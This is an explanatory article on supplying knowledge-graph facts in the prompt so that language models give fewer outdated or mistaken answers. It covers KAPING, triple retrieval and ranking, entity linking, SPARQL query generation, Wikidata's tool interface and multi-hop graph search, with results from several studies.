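# Supplying knowledge-graph facts in the prompt to correct a language model's outdated or mistaken knowledge

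## Why language models give outdated answers, and what a knowledge graph offers

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on an enormous body of text gives it this ability and also stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These facts are called its parametric knowledge. When someone asks a question and supplies nothing else, the model answers closed-book, using only its parametric knowledge. Some of these answers are outdated or were never true.

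One remedy is to look up the relevant facts in a database, write them out as short statements and put them before the question in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) introduced a simple version of this method called KAPING (Knowledge-Augmented language model PromptING), which involves no training at any step.

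### The knowledge cutoff

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which events are absent from its training data, and developers tend to release a model many months after that date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) lists both dates for several products. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, and Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, both with a cutoff of January 2025. Models like these are already most of a year out of date at release, and people continue to use them well after that.

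The cutoff is also less clear-cut than a single date suggests. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines a database of statements that researchers extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. About 2.7 million of the statements contain a date. The number per year peaks at 2020, four years before the model's stated cutoff of June 2024, and falls sharply around the cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), researchers asked models about the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. No model's answers pointed to one consistent year.

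Outdated answers are most common for recent changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on questions whose answers have reversed over time, in fields such as medicine, law and software. All twelve had perfect or near-perfect scores on long-settled reversals, but on recent ones GPT-4o fell to 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 to 87%, although the recent questions may have been somewhat harder for other reasons. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on clinical guidelines also falls the newer the guideline is, and that the training cutoff alone does not explain this. The decline is probably partly due to text about any event accumulating for years afterward. A minister who took office shortly before the cutoff has a handful of mentions in the training data, compared with thousands for the predecessor.

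### Three causes of a false answer

Baek and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as potentially "incomplete, incorrect, and outdated", and each word corresponds to a different cause of error.

A model may never have learned a fact, either because it dates from after the training cutoff or because hardly anyone wrote about it. In such cases, models seldom leave the answer blank. They often hallucinate instead, giving a fluent, plausible answer that is false or unsupported.

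The model may also have learned the fact wrongly. Its training text comes from snapshots that developers collected at different times and from different kinds of sources, including wikis and social media. According to *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge* (2025), inaccuracies and contradictions in that text are as much of a problem as the passage of time.

Or the fact was true and has since changed. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, give this case an exact definition. Take a fact φ, made up of an entity and a relation, such as Pennsylvania and its governor. Write a\*(φ, t) for the right answer at time t, and τ for the model's effective cutoff, the latest date that its training data represent. The fact has drifted for that model when

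a\*(φ, τ) ≠ a\*(φ, now).

Whether a fact has drifted therefore depends on the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta with a cutoff of September 2022, named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Shapiro. The same fact hasn't drifted for a model whose training data run into 2024.

Baek and colleagues use "hallucination" for all three kinds of error. Other researchers count outdated answers separately, and for good reason, since an outdated answer is much harder to notice. Elbadry and colleagues measured the entropy of each answer in six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it concentrates on one, so it serves as a rough gauge of confidence. They then flagged the high-entropy answers as suspect. On average 55% of the answers that named a former office-holder slipped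 through, and 31% were more confident than the median correct answer. Looking facts up only when a model seems unsure would miss a great many outdated answers. (A detector that they trained on the models' internal activations did far better, so some trace of the staleness does exist inside the network.)

Supplying the right fact can in principle correct an error from any of these causes, but it doesn't help when a model has the facts and draws the wrong conclusion from them. In a 2025 study of language models in medicine, physicians traced 64 to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning, so perfect lookup would not have fixed most of them. The share is surely lower, though not zero, for simple factual questions such as "Who runs this company?", which require less inference than clinical ones.

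### How often the answer is out of date

In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) measured the problem using 130 facts that change over time: 78 about heads of state and government in 47 large economies, 28 about the clubs and teams of well-known athletes, and 24 about who leads a company or other organisation. They picked famous subjects because these are the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data. They asked each model every question in three wordings, all in the present tense and with no date.

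For the answer key they went to Wikidata, a public database that volunteers keep up to date and that lists former values next to current ones. An answer was correct if it matched the current value on 18 December 2023, outdated if it matched a former value, and irrelevant if it matched nothing on the list. A model that never learned the fact can land in the irrelevant group, and so can one that learned it wrongly, or one that the three wordings simply failed to prompt. Here are five of the 24 models:

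| Model (year of release) | Correct | Outdated | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| Llama-2 Chat (2023) | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Llama-3 (2024) | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| Llama-3 Instruct (2024) | 76% | 14% | 10% |

The scoring was generous because it counted a fact as correct if any of the three answers was correct, and as outdated only if none was correct and at least one gave a former value. Most of the models changed their answers when the wording changed slightly, so a person who asked about each fact only once would have got fewer correct answers than the table shows.

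In the two Llama-3 rows, the outdated share drops from 36% for the plain version to 14% for the Instruct version. Meta made the Instruct version by training the plain one further to follow instructions, which is unlikely to have taught it the names of dozens of new office-holders. Mousavi and colleagues also added "Answer with the name only" to the Instruct version's prompts, which makes the comparison less clear, but it looks as though the plain version had already learned some of the current names and gave the old ones anyway.

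The balance between outdated and invented answers also depends heavily on which facts are tested. In DyKnow, Llama-2 Chat gave three times as many outdated answers as irrelevant ones. Elbadry and colleagues tested the same model on facts about 1,334 entities, many of them far from famous, such as the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva, whose coach the model was asked to name. Among facts that had changed, the model named a former holder 355 times and someone who had never held the post 864 times. All six models in their study gave more invented answers than outdated ones. The two studies differ in design, so their counts aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern makes sense because a model has an old answer for a head of state but often has none for an obscure coach.

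DyKnow's percentages are out of date because the models it tested are several generations old. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen somewhat newer models on facts up to the end of 2024. Its questions named a date or a period ("Who served as the CEO of Apple on 1 January 1998?"), so the scores measure how well models recall dated facts, not how often they give outdated answers. GPT-4o did best, with 72% right when the question gave a single date and 76% when it gave a period. Average scores varied widely by subject: about 80 for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for other organisations.

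In the most recent measurement, *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on Vietnam's administrative reform. On 1 July 2025 the country cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and redrew nearly all of its wards, which made thousands of facts obsolete in a single day. Phan and Nguyen first checked which models had learned of the reform. Their questions mentioned it and asked for the present province of wards whose old province had merged into another. Twenty models passed by answering at least half of these questions correctly.

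They then asked those twenty models the question without mentioning the reform. Fourteen, including GPT-6, named only the new province at most 11% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave the old one every time. Claude Opus 5.5 named only the new one 52% of the time, close to the best result. When they began the question with "as of" and a recent month, six of the twenty models named only the new province every time.

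Some of these results are less bad than they sound. Naming an abolished district in the question encourages a model to give the old province, and the strict score counts an answer as a failure if it gives both provinces, as several Claude models did. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2%, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province somewhere. The wording of the question doesn't fully explain the outdated answers, though. When Phan and Nguyen left the old province out of the question, a DeepSeek model still gave it 98% of the time. These results cover one reform in one language, so the exact rates may not carry over to other facts, but they show that outdated answers did not go away as models got bigger.

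### When the model holds both facts

The Vietnamese result complicates the list of causes. A model can learn both the old fact and the new one correctly and still answer with the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. They tested four small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which a post, such as head of state, chief executive or football coach, passed from one person to another. For each model, they kept only the cases where it could produce the newer name when the question included a date. In 4.1 to 10.3% of these, the model ranked the older name above the newer one without a date. Adding a one-line date at the start of the prompt brought the newer name back in 61 to 81% of these conflicts.

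The conflict was fairly rare in small models but was the usual outcome for the large ones in the Vietnamese test. The difference may come from the models or from the facts (much has been written about a province that existed for decades), and the two studies can't separate these explanations.

Adding a date to the question works only when the newer fact is already in the model's weights, and most of Phan and Nguyen's 67 models failed the initial check. The date can also introduce errors, as when Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to place wards that had not changed province in a neighbouring one. Supplying the current fact in the prompt gives the model the new value whether or not training covered it. Researchers call a disagreement between the prompt and the weights a context-memory conflict. How the model handles such a conflict is an open question, and much of the method's success depends on it.

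### Triples, and facts with dates

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as named relations between entities, such as people, books, clubs and countries. Each fact is a triple, (subject, relation, object), for example (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so the facts form a network. Each step along a relation from one entity to the next is called a hop. "Which club does Cristiano Ronaldo play for?" takes one hop. "In which country is Cristiano Ronaldo's club?" is a two-hop question because it needs two linked triples, one from the player to the club and one from the club to the country.

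Wikidata is the knowledge graph that most of the studies above draw on. A bare triple has no room for time, so Wikidata attaches qualifiers to it, extra fields that can hold a start date and an end date. Mousavi and colleagues use Ronaldo's entry as their illustration. When they wrote, the more recent part of it looked like this:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
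| Cristiano Ronaldo | member of sports team | Real Madrid | 2009 | 2018 |
| Cristiano Ronaldo | member of sports team | Juventus FC | 2018 | 2021 |
| Cristiano Ronaldo | member of sports team | Manchester United F.C. | 2021 | 2022 |
| Cristiano Ronaldo | member of sports team | Al-Nassr | 2023 | (none) |

When a player changes clubs, an editor adds a row for the new club and fills in the end date of the previous one. A researcher can then use the same entry to find the player's current club and his club in 2019, and to tell that "Juventus" is an outdated answer while "Lakers" was never correct. A language model's weights contain no such end dates to look up or fill in.

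The accuracy of the dates depends on the editing. Zhu and colleagues found that Wikidata's dates for athletes were often inaccurate, and that entries could become chaotic when a footballer went out on loan, so they took career data from a sports website instead. A program that copies only subject, relation and object into the prompt omits the dates, so the prompt would list four clubs for Ronaldo with nothing to show which is current.

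### The method in four steps

Baek and colleagues explain KAPING with the question "Who is the author of Lady Susan?"

1. Find the entity. The program picks out the name "Lady Susan" and matches it to the right entry in the knowledge graph. This matching is called entity linking, and existing tools do it.
2. Collect its triples. The program gathers every fact attached to that entry. The author will be among them, but so will things like the genre and the date of publication, which are no help with this question.
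3. Keep the relevant ones. A retriever, the component that selects what enters the prompt, compares the question with each triple and keeps the few that are closest to it in meaning. It can only compare text with text, so the program first turns each triple into a string of words, a step called verbalisation. KAPING does this in the plainest way possible, by writing out subject, relation and object in order: "(Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)".
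4. Put them before the question. The surviving triples go at the top of the prompt, one per line under a short instruction, with the question below them.

The model then generates an answer as usual. A closed-book model draws its answer y from the probability distribution P(y | x), where x is the question. With KAPING, the model draws from P(y | k, x), where k is the block of supplied facts. Only the condition changes, and the function P, which the weights define, stays the same.

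This makes KAPING a form of retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches external material, usually passages of text, and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Baek and colleagues argue that triples suit question answering better than passages because they are short, and because the model only has to pick out the one triple that contains the answer instead of reading through a long document full of other names. The main alternative to retrieval is knowledge editing, which changes what a model says about chosen facts without full retraining, either by altering some of its weights or by attaching an external memory. Mousavi and colleagues tried four such methods on outdated models and judged the results very limited.

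Baek and colleagues claim three advantages for their method besides the gains in accuracy they report. The first is that it needs no retraining, which is true because it uses an off-the-shelf language model, entity linker and retriever. The same set-up works with any model that accepts a prompt.

Facts in a knowledge graph can also be updated. Once someone corrects an entry, the model can use the new value to answer the next question without being retrained. But this moves the problem of outdated facts to the graph at least as much as it solves it. Baek and colleagues describe the graph as containing "accurate and up-to-date facts", which assumes that its editors keep it current. If nobody has corrected an entry, the old value will go into the prompt.

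Knowledge graphs also promise answers that people can check. A reader can't tell where a closed-book answer like "Jane Austen" came from, but with KAPING they can check whether it appears in the supplied triples. If it doesn't, the model has departed from the facts it was given. A match is weaker evidence that the model used those facts, because GPT-3 may well have learned who wrote *Lady Susan* during training and would then have given the right name without the triple.

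## Finding the facts that bear on a question

A correct triple helps only if the program can find it among the enormous number of others in the graph. Wikidata has about 119 million entries, according to Wikimedia Deutschland, the organisation that runs it. KAPING uses entity linking to find candidate triples in Wikidata, then keeps the ten most similar to the question. If either step fails, the model answers without the fact it needed.

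### Why the program has to choose

The entity in Baek and colleagues' opening example has 60 triples in Wikidata, most of them irrelevant to the question. In WebQSP, a widely used set of test questions, 27% of the questions involve entities with more than 1,000 triples.

Baek and colleagues limited the input to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a thousand triples would exceed that limit many times over. Current models accept much longer prompts, so space is less of a problem. But each extra triple still requires more computation, and irrelevant ones can lead a model to a wrong answer.

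### Ranking triples by similarity

To compare a question with a triple, the program uses an embedding model. This is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program embeds the question once and embeds every candidate triple after writing it out as text. It then scores each triple, usually by cosine similarity:

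sim(q, t) = E(q) · E(v(t)) / ( ‖E(q)‖ ‖E(v(t))‖ )

Here q is the question, t is a triple, v(t) is the triple written out as text, and E is the embedding model. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

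Take the question "Which club does Cristiano Ronaldo play for?" and four triples from his entry. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Triple | Invented score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| (Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Juventus FC) | 0.74 | 1 |
| (Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Al-Nassr) | 0.72 | 2 |
| (Cristiano Ronaldo, occupation, association football player) | 0.58 | 3 |
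| (Cristiano Ronaldo, place of birth, Funchal) | 0.27 | 4 |

The program keeps the K triples with the highest scores. If K is 2, both clubs go into the prompt. If K is 1, only Juventus does, even though Ronaldo left the club in 2021. The scores are made up, but one should expect a near-tie because the triples differ only in the club's name and neither contains a date. Similarity is useful for finding facts on the right topic, but not for choosing the current fact over an old one.

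KAPING sets K to 10 and considers only one-hop triples, which directly include an entity from the question. It has no minimum score, so it selects ten triples even when none in the entry are relevant.

### How often the answer is among the ten

Baek and colleagues used two measures of retrieval. The reciprocal rank of a question is 1 divided by the position of the first triple that contains a correct answer. In the Ronaldo example the answer is in second place, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all N questions:

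MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

If the answers to three questions ranked first, second and tenth, the MRR would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Top-K accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the K highest-ranked triples contains an answer. For KAPING, top-10 accuracy matters more than MRR because the model sees all ten triples.

The test used WebQSP with two graphs, Wikidata and the older Freebase. It also used Mintaka, a set of deliberately complex questions that includes comparisons and superlatives. Baek and colleagues compared three ways to choose the triples: at random, by how common the triple's relation is in the whole graph ("popular"), and by similarity, using the off-the-shelf embedding model MPNet. The table gives the share of questions with an answer among the ten chosen triples.

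| Question set | Random | Popular | Similarity (MPNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP with Freebase | 25.1% | 15.9% | 60.6% |
| WebQSP with Wikidata | 22.6% | 15.9% | 64.4% |
| Mintaka with Wikidata | 11.5% | 12.5% | 25.4% |

Selecting facts by their similarity to the question works clearly better than the other methods. On WebQSP, selecting facts with the most common relations does worse than selecting at random, probably because nearly every entry in the graph has those relations, such as the one giving its type, and people rarely need to ask about them.

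The ranking is much less reliable at choosing which triple to put first. The top-ranked triple contained an answer for 40.3% of WebQSP questions with Freebase, 33.4% with Wikidata and only 7.5% of Mintaka questions. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.47, 0.43 and 0.13, respectively. Including 30 triples in the prompt instead of ten raised the share of questions with an answer among the triples to 64.5%, 70.7% and 35.4%, but made the prompt longer.

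Replacing MPNet with TAS-B, which encodes questions and triples separately, made little difference. TAS-B raised MRR on WebQSP by three to four points out of 100, but its top-10 figures were all within about a point of MPNet's.

The low Mintaka score is mostly due to answers missing from the one-hop triples. Only 40% of Mintaka's questions have an answer among those triples, so even a perfect ranking could not score higher than that. Many of the other questions need a chain of two or more facts. If the score and the 40% refer to the same questions, similarity found the answer in roughly 64% of the cases where it was present.

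Both measures also slightly overstate how often the right fact is found, since they count any triple that contains the answer, even if it states a different fact. If someone died in the city where they were born, the "place of birth" triple counts as a hit for a question about where they died. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which deals with systems that search a graph in several steps, uses separate scores for finding the answer and finding the supporting facts. The first is the share of questions for which a correct answer appears among the entities returned. The second is the share of the supporting triples, as marked by the test set, that the system retrieved.

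### Matching a name to the right entry

All of these retrieval figures depend on the program starting from the right entry. It did so in its main tests because WebQSP and Mintaka come with labels for the entities in each question. Questions from actual users have no such labels, so an entity linker has to supply them.

*GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) uses the question "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?" Wikidata has one entry for the 1994 film and another for pulp fiction as a common noun. If the linker picks the common noun, every triple the program collects will be about the wrong thing, and no ranking of the triples can correct the error.

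Baek and colleagues reran Mintaka with an automatic linker called ReFinED in place of the labels. The share of questions that one-hop facts could answer fell from 40% to 22%, which means that the linker lost nearly half of the answerable questions before any ranking took place. Here is what happened to the models' accuracy:

| Model (parameters) | No facts | Facts, labelled entities | Facts, automatic linking |
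|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (3B) | 14.3% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| T5 (11B) | 17.1% | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| OPT (2.7B) | 19.8% | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| OPT (13B) | 26.8% | 33.4% | 28.4% |
| T0 (3B) | 14.8% | 20.7% | 18.5% |
| T0 (11B) | 23.7% | 29.5% | 27.1% |

Baek and colleagues call this a slight decrease, which seems to understate it. The facts improved OPT 13B's score by 6.5 points when the entities were labelled but by only 1.6 points when they weren't, a loss of three quarters of the benefit. The other five models kept between 54% and 63% of their gains. For both OPT models, ten random triples about the labelled entity helped at least as much (28.1% and 28.4%) as the ten most similar triples about the entity the linker chose.

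Recent measurements suggest that entity linkers, which match names in a text to knowledge-graph entries, still make many mistakes on unfamiliar material. *ENEIDE* (2026) tested three linkers on historical Italian texts in which the names were already marked, so the linkers only had to choose the Wikidata entry for each. The best one was right 68.9% of the time on texts that mostly mention contemporary politicians and organisations, and 59.8% of the time on texts full of classical and literary references. The linkers had learned from Wikipedia, where politicians are better represented.

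*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) builds a new graph from facts that a language model produces, and it reports better results on a related task. When its program matched a newly mentioned name to an existing entry with the same name, the match was correct in 91 of 100 sampled cases.

This is a problem for the whole method, because a model most needs supplied facts about obscure people and organisations. If the Italian results are typical, a linker is also more likely to get those names wrong.

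### Retrievers trained on graph questions

An off-the-shelf embedding model has had no training in which triples lead to answers. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight-over-Graph*, train a scorer for exactly that. They take questions whose answers are known, along with the path of triples that leads to each answer. Every triple t on the path gets the label y = 1 and every other candidate gets y = 0. Training then adjusts the scorer to minimise

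L = −Σ [ y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s)) ]

where s is the triple's score, σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all the candidate triples. The loss is large when the scorer gives a low score to a triple on the path, or a high score to one that leads nowhere.

A language model first breaks the question into smaller ones, and the scorer compares each triple with those. The system also replaces the fixed K with score thresholds. The program keeps exploring from a triple only if it scores above 0.1, and shows it to the language model only if it scores above 0.7. When only one triple is useful, the prompt therefore need not include nine irrelevant ones.

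With GPT-4o as the language model, the system's first answer was correct for 89.7% of WebQSP questions. GPT-4o got 58.2% without a graph and 84.7% with Subgraph-RAG, an earlier graph retriever. On ComplexWebQuestions, a harder set derived from WebQSP, the system got 80.2%, compared with 56.4% for Subgraph-RAG. Some of that lead comes from how the system handles long chains of facts.

The language model needs no training, but the scorer must be trained on example questions with known paths, which gives up one of KAPING's main advantages. The system also needs its starting entities identified beforehand, so entity linking remains a separate problem. Both test sets use Freebase, which Walter and Bast note has been read-only since 2015. High scores on these tests are evidence that a retriever can navigate a graph, but not that it would retrieve a recently changed fact.

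### Queries that the model writes

A graph database can also answer exact queries. SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs like Wikidata, lets a program request everything that fits a pattern of triples and filter the results by date, count them or sort them.

*GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) gives the example "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" The query has to use Wikidata's relation for holding a position (P39) and its entry for Governor of Ohio (Q17989863). It also has to look for a term that started by 31 December 2011 and either ended later or has no end date, since the governor might still be in office. With today's date in the filter, the same query would return the current governor. A similarity score over undated triples can't select the governor for a given date.

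Language models can write SPARQL with correct syntax, and they can generally supply P39 because so many published queries use it. Without help, though, a model is very unlikely to produce the correct identifier for the governorship of Ohio, Q17989863, and will instead generate a plausible-looking one that is almost certainly wrong.

GRASP gives the model functions to search for an entity by name, search for a relation by meaning (using cosine similarity), list some of an entity's triples, and run a draft query to see its results. The model alternates between these functions until it produces a final query, and none of this requires training.

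Walter and Bast scored the queries by F1, which is high only when most of the returned answers are right and few of the right answers are missing. GPT-4.1 scored 75.3 out of 100 on WikiWebQuestions, an adaptation of WebQSP to Wikidata, and 72.5 on QALD-10, a set of real-world questions. It scored only 40.8 on SPINACH, which is based on requests from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help with difficult queries. Qwen2.5 72B, an open model, scored 61.7 on QALD-10 with the search functions but 43.8 when it could only run queries.

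The ten triples KAPING selected contained an answer for 64.4% of the WebQSP questions on Wikidata, with the entities labelled in advance. GRASP had to find the entities itself and still scored 75.3 on a closely related question set. The comparison is loose because the questions and measures differ, but it favours query writing when the model is strong.

Smaller models do much worse, with Qwen2.5 7B scoring 37.0 on WikiWebQuestions and Qwen2.5 72B scoring 68.7. GRISP, a later system by Walter and Bast, addresses this by training a 7-billion-parameter model specifically for the task. The model first drafts the query with ordinary names, such as "Pulp Fiction" and "director", in place of identifiers. The program then replaces the names with identifiers from left to right. For each name, it searches an index for up to ten candidates, and the model ranks them along with a "none" option.

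The graph helps the program catch mistakes. After the program chooses the film, it looks for "director" only among the relations in the film's entry. If the model had chosen the common noun, the search would have found no plausible relation, and the program would have gone back and tried the film. KAPING has no comparable way to recover from a bad link.

GRISP scored 79.5 on WikiWebQuestions, taking about four seconds per question, and 90.8 on SimpleQuestions, where a single triple is enough. It scored only 47.6 on QALD-10. In a direct comparison on that set, GRASP with GPT-4.1 was far more accurate but took 22 seconds per question, compared with six for GRISP.

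Queries can also fail because Wikidata can store the same kind of information in several ways, and a query written for the wrong one returns empty or incomplete results. Walter and Bast also found that GRASP's model tended to make up relations instead of searching for them, even after its queries had failed. The program can at least recognize an empty result as a sign that something went wrong, whereas KAPING's ten triples look much the same whether or not they contain the answer.

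### Tool access to public graphs

The functions in GRASP are an example of tool calls, in which a model requests an action from an outside program and continues once it has the result. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) uses only four tools. Two list the relations that lead out of an entity or into it, and two list the entities at the other end of a relation. The model gets up to five rounds of calls per question.

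Public databases now offer such tools themselves. Wikidata released its set in October 2025. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting language models to outside tools and data, so any program that supports the standard can use it. There are six tools:

- `search_items` finds candidate entries for a name or description.
- `search_properties` does the same for relations.
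- `get_statements` lists an entry's triples.
- `get_statement_values` gives the full details for one relation of an entry.
- `get_instance_and_subclass_hierarchy` traces what type of thing an entry is.
- `execute_sparql` runs a query.

Wikidata's instructions are to search first and run a query only after confirming the entries and relations. Saadé (2025), who works on the project at Wikimedia Deutschland, presents this as a way to reduce invented identifiers. Both search tools combine keywords with vector similarity, so similarity search is now used to find the right entry and relation rather than to choose the facts. The vector database behind the search is accessed 100,000 to 150,000 times a month, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*.

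The choice of tool matters for facts that change, because `get_statements` leaves out qualifiers. A model that used it to look up Ronaldo's career would get his clubs without dates, and would have to call `get_statement_values` or write a query to learn which club is current.

Google offers a similar service for Data Commons, its collection of public statistics. One sample request in Data Commons (2025) is to compare life expectancy, inequality and economic growth across the BRICS countries. Figures like these change every year. Google released the server in September 2025, and at first developers had to run it on their own machines. Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, explains that some high-security environments don't allow that. Google has hosted a version on its cloud since February 2026.

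Some questions need facts from more than one database, so the model also has to identify which databases to query. In *Agentic SPARQL*, Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for a query to find Tim Berners-Lee's publications in DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, that also appear in Wikidata. The query looked reasonable, but it used the wrong address for a database and the wrong names for that database's relations. Their tools let a model look up descriptions of the available databases before it writes a query.

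Each tool call normally adds its results to the conversation, and models tend to lose accuracy as their input grows. This is the same problem that KAPING's top ten was meant to solve. *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) proposes keeping the results in a program's memory and letting the model look up only the parts it needs. It predicts that this will improve accuracy, mostly on questions that take several hops, and that an open model running on a single graphics processor could then match commercial ones.

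## Questions that need a chain of facts

KAPING considers only triples that directly include an entity from the question, so it never retrieves the second fact that a two-hop question depends on. Collecting triples two hops away as well makes many more answers available, but it also adds far more irrelevant facts, which make the answers harder to find.

### How the candidates multiply

The question "In which country is Cristiano Ronaldo's club?" requires the triple (Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Al-Nassr) and then (Al-Nassr, country, Saudi Arabia). A program that starts from Ronaldo's entry can't determine in advance which of his triples leads to the answer, so to be sure of reaching the second triple, it has to collect the facts about everything one hop away, including his clubs, birthplace, awards and the languages he speaks.

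Suppose that every entry has b triples and that each leads to a new entity. The number of candidates within h hops is then

b + b² + … + bʰ.

If b is 60, as for the entity in Baek and colleagues' opening example, there are 60 candidates within one hop, 3,660 within two and 219,660 within three. Real entries are much more uneven, since a country can have thousands of triples and a date of birth has no triples leading out of it, but the number of candidates still grows in this way.

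Similarity ranking also works less well on the second hop, because the retriever scores each triple separately. The triple (Al-Nassr, country, Saudi Arabia) doesn't mention Ronaldo. The triple (Cristiano Ronaldo, country of citizenship, Portugal) mentions both him and a country, so it will probably score higher, even though it answers a different question.

Baek and colleagues tested both one-hop and two-hop triples. On Mintaka, one-hop triples are enough to answer 40% of the questions, and two-hop triples 62%. The table shows how often the selected triples contained an answer.

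| Question set | Top 10, one hop | Top 10, two hops | Top 30, one hop | Top 30, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP with Freebase | 60.6% | 58.5% | 64.5% | 65.2% |
| WebQSP with Wikidata | 64.4% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Mintaka with Wikidata | 25.4% | 26.7% | 35.4% | 40.0% |

On Mintaka, the extra hop made another 22% of the questions answerable, but results for the top ten triples improved by barely one point. On WebQSP, they got slightly worse. The second hop had diluted the pool. On Mintaka, ten triples chosen at random contained an answer 11.5% of the time with one hop and 1.8% with two. The wider search does help when the prompt includes thirty triples, but the prompt is then three times as long.

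### Exploring one hop at a time

To keep the candidate paths from multiplying, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, have the language model discard most of them after every hop. The method takes a question, a graph, a width N (how many paths to keep) and a maximum depth D (how many hops to try). Both N and D are set to 3. Their example asks for the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra.

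1. The model picks out the entity in the question, Canberra.
2. The program lists every relation that leads into or out of Canberra, using two fixed queries. The model scores the relations and keeps three: "capital of", "country" and "territory".
3. The program looks up the entities at the other end, which are Australia (twice) and the Australian Capital Territory. The model scores these too and keeps the best paths.
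4. The model judges whether the paths contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, the search continues from the new entities.

The second hop finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese). The graph in this example has no triple for the majority party, so the model uses its parametric knowledge of which party Albanese belongs to. If three hops don't find enough facts to answer the question, the model answers from its parametric knowledge alone.

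Each hop takes up to N calls to score relations, N calls to score entities and one to judge the result, and the answer takes one more. The maximum is therefore

2ND + D + 1,

or 22 calls with the usual settings. Many searches stop early, so the average was 14.3 calls on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and 11.2 on WebQSP. A cheaper variant picks the entities at random and asks the model only about relations, which lowers the maximum to 13.

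None of this requires training. On CWQ, GPT-4 got 46.0% of questions right when it wrote out its reasoning without a graph. With a graph, it got 67.6% or 69.5%, depending on the variant of the method.

The search depends heavily on keeping several paths. When Sun and colleagues tested ChatGPT on samples of 1,000 questions and kept only the best path at each step, accuracy on CWQ fell from 58.8% to 30.1%, below the 37.6% that ChatGPT got with no graph. Accuracy falls because mistakes accumulate. Each hop requires choosing a relation and an entity. If each choice is right with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, a single path is still correct after h hops with probability p²ʰ. At p = 0.9, that is 66% after two hops and 53% after three.

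An embedding model can do the scoring instead, which reduces the calls to D + 1, or four. With SentenceBERT, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 66.3% on WebQSP and from 58.8% to 51.7% on CWQ. Keeping five paths instead of three recovered some of the loss on WebQSP, raising accuracy to 68.5% without extra calls.

The paths are also a less reliable record of the model's reasoning than they appear to be. Roughly 20% of the correct answers relied only on the model's parametric knowledge, and about 7% combined it with facts from the graph. In another analysis of correct answers, about 21% came with paths that shared no relation with the reference path. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the model finding new routes through the graph. Some may be valid, but others could be irrelevant facts attached to an answer that came from parametric knowledge.

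### Branches pruned too early

Hop-by-hop search can also drop the right fact before reaching the one that identifies it, and a better judge wouldn't fix this. Hong and colleagues give the example "Which song performed by singer A won award B?" The first hop leads from the singer to all of the singer's songs, and nothing yet distinguishes the winning song because the award is one hop further on. If there are 100 songs and the program keeps three, the right one has a 3% chance of being kept, and later hops can't recover it if it is dropped.

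One real example asks who leads the country whose anthem is "Libya, Libya, Libya". Ordinarily this takes two hops, from the anthem to the country and from the country to its leader. It takes four in Freebase, which puts a nameless node in the middle of each link, for instance to represent a term of office. The path runs from the anthem to `m.0h89drz`, then to Libya, then to `m.011n4mp5`, and then to Abdullah al-Thani. Identifiers like these give a scorer almost no information. A conventional search reached the triple joining Libya to `m.011n4mp5` but never found the name on the other side, and it answered "Unknown".

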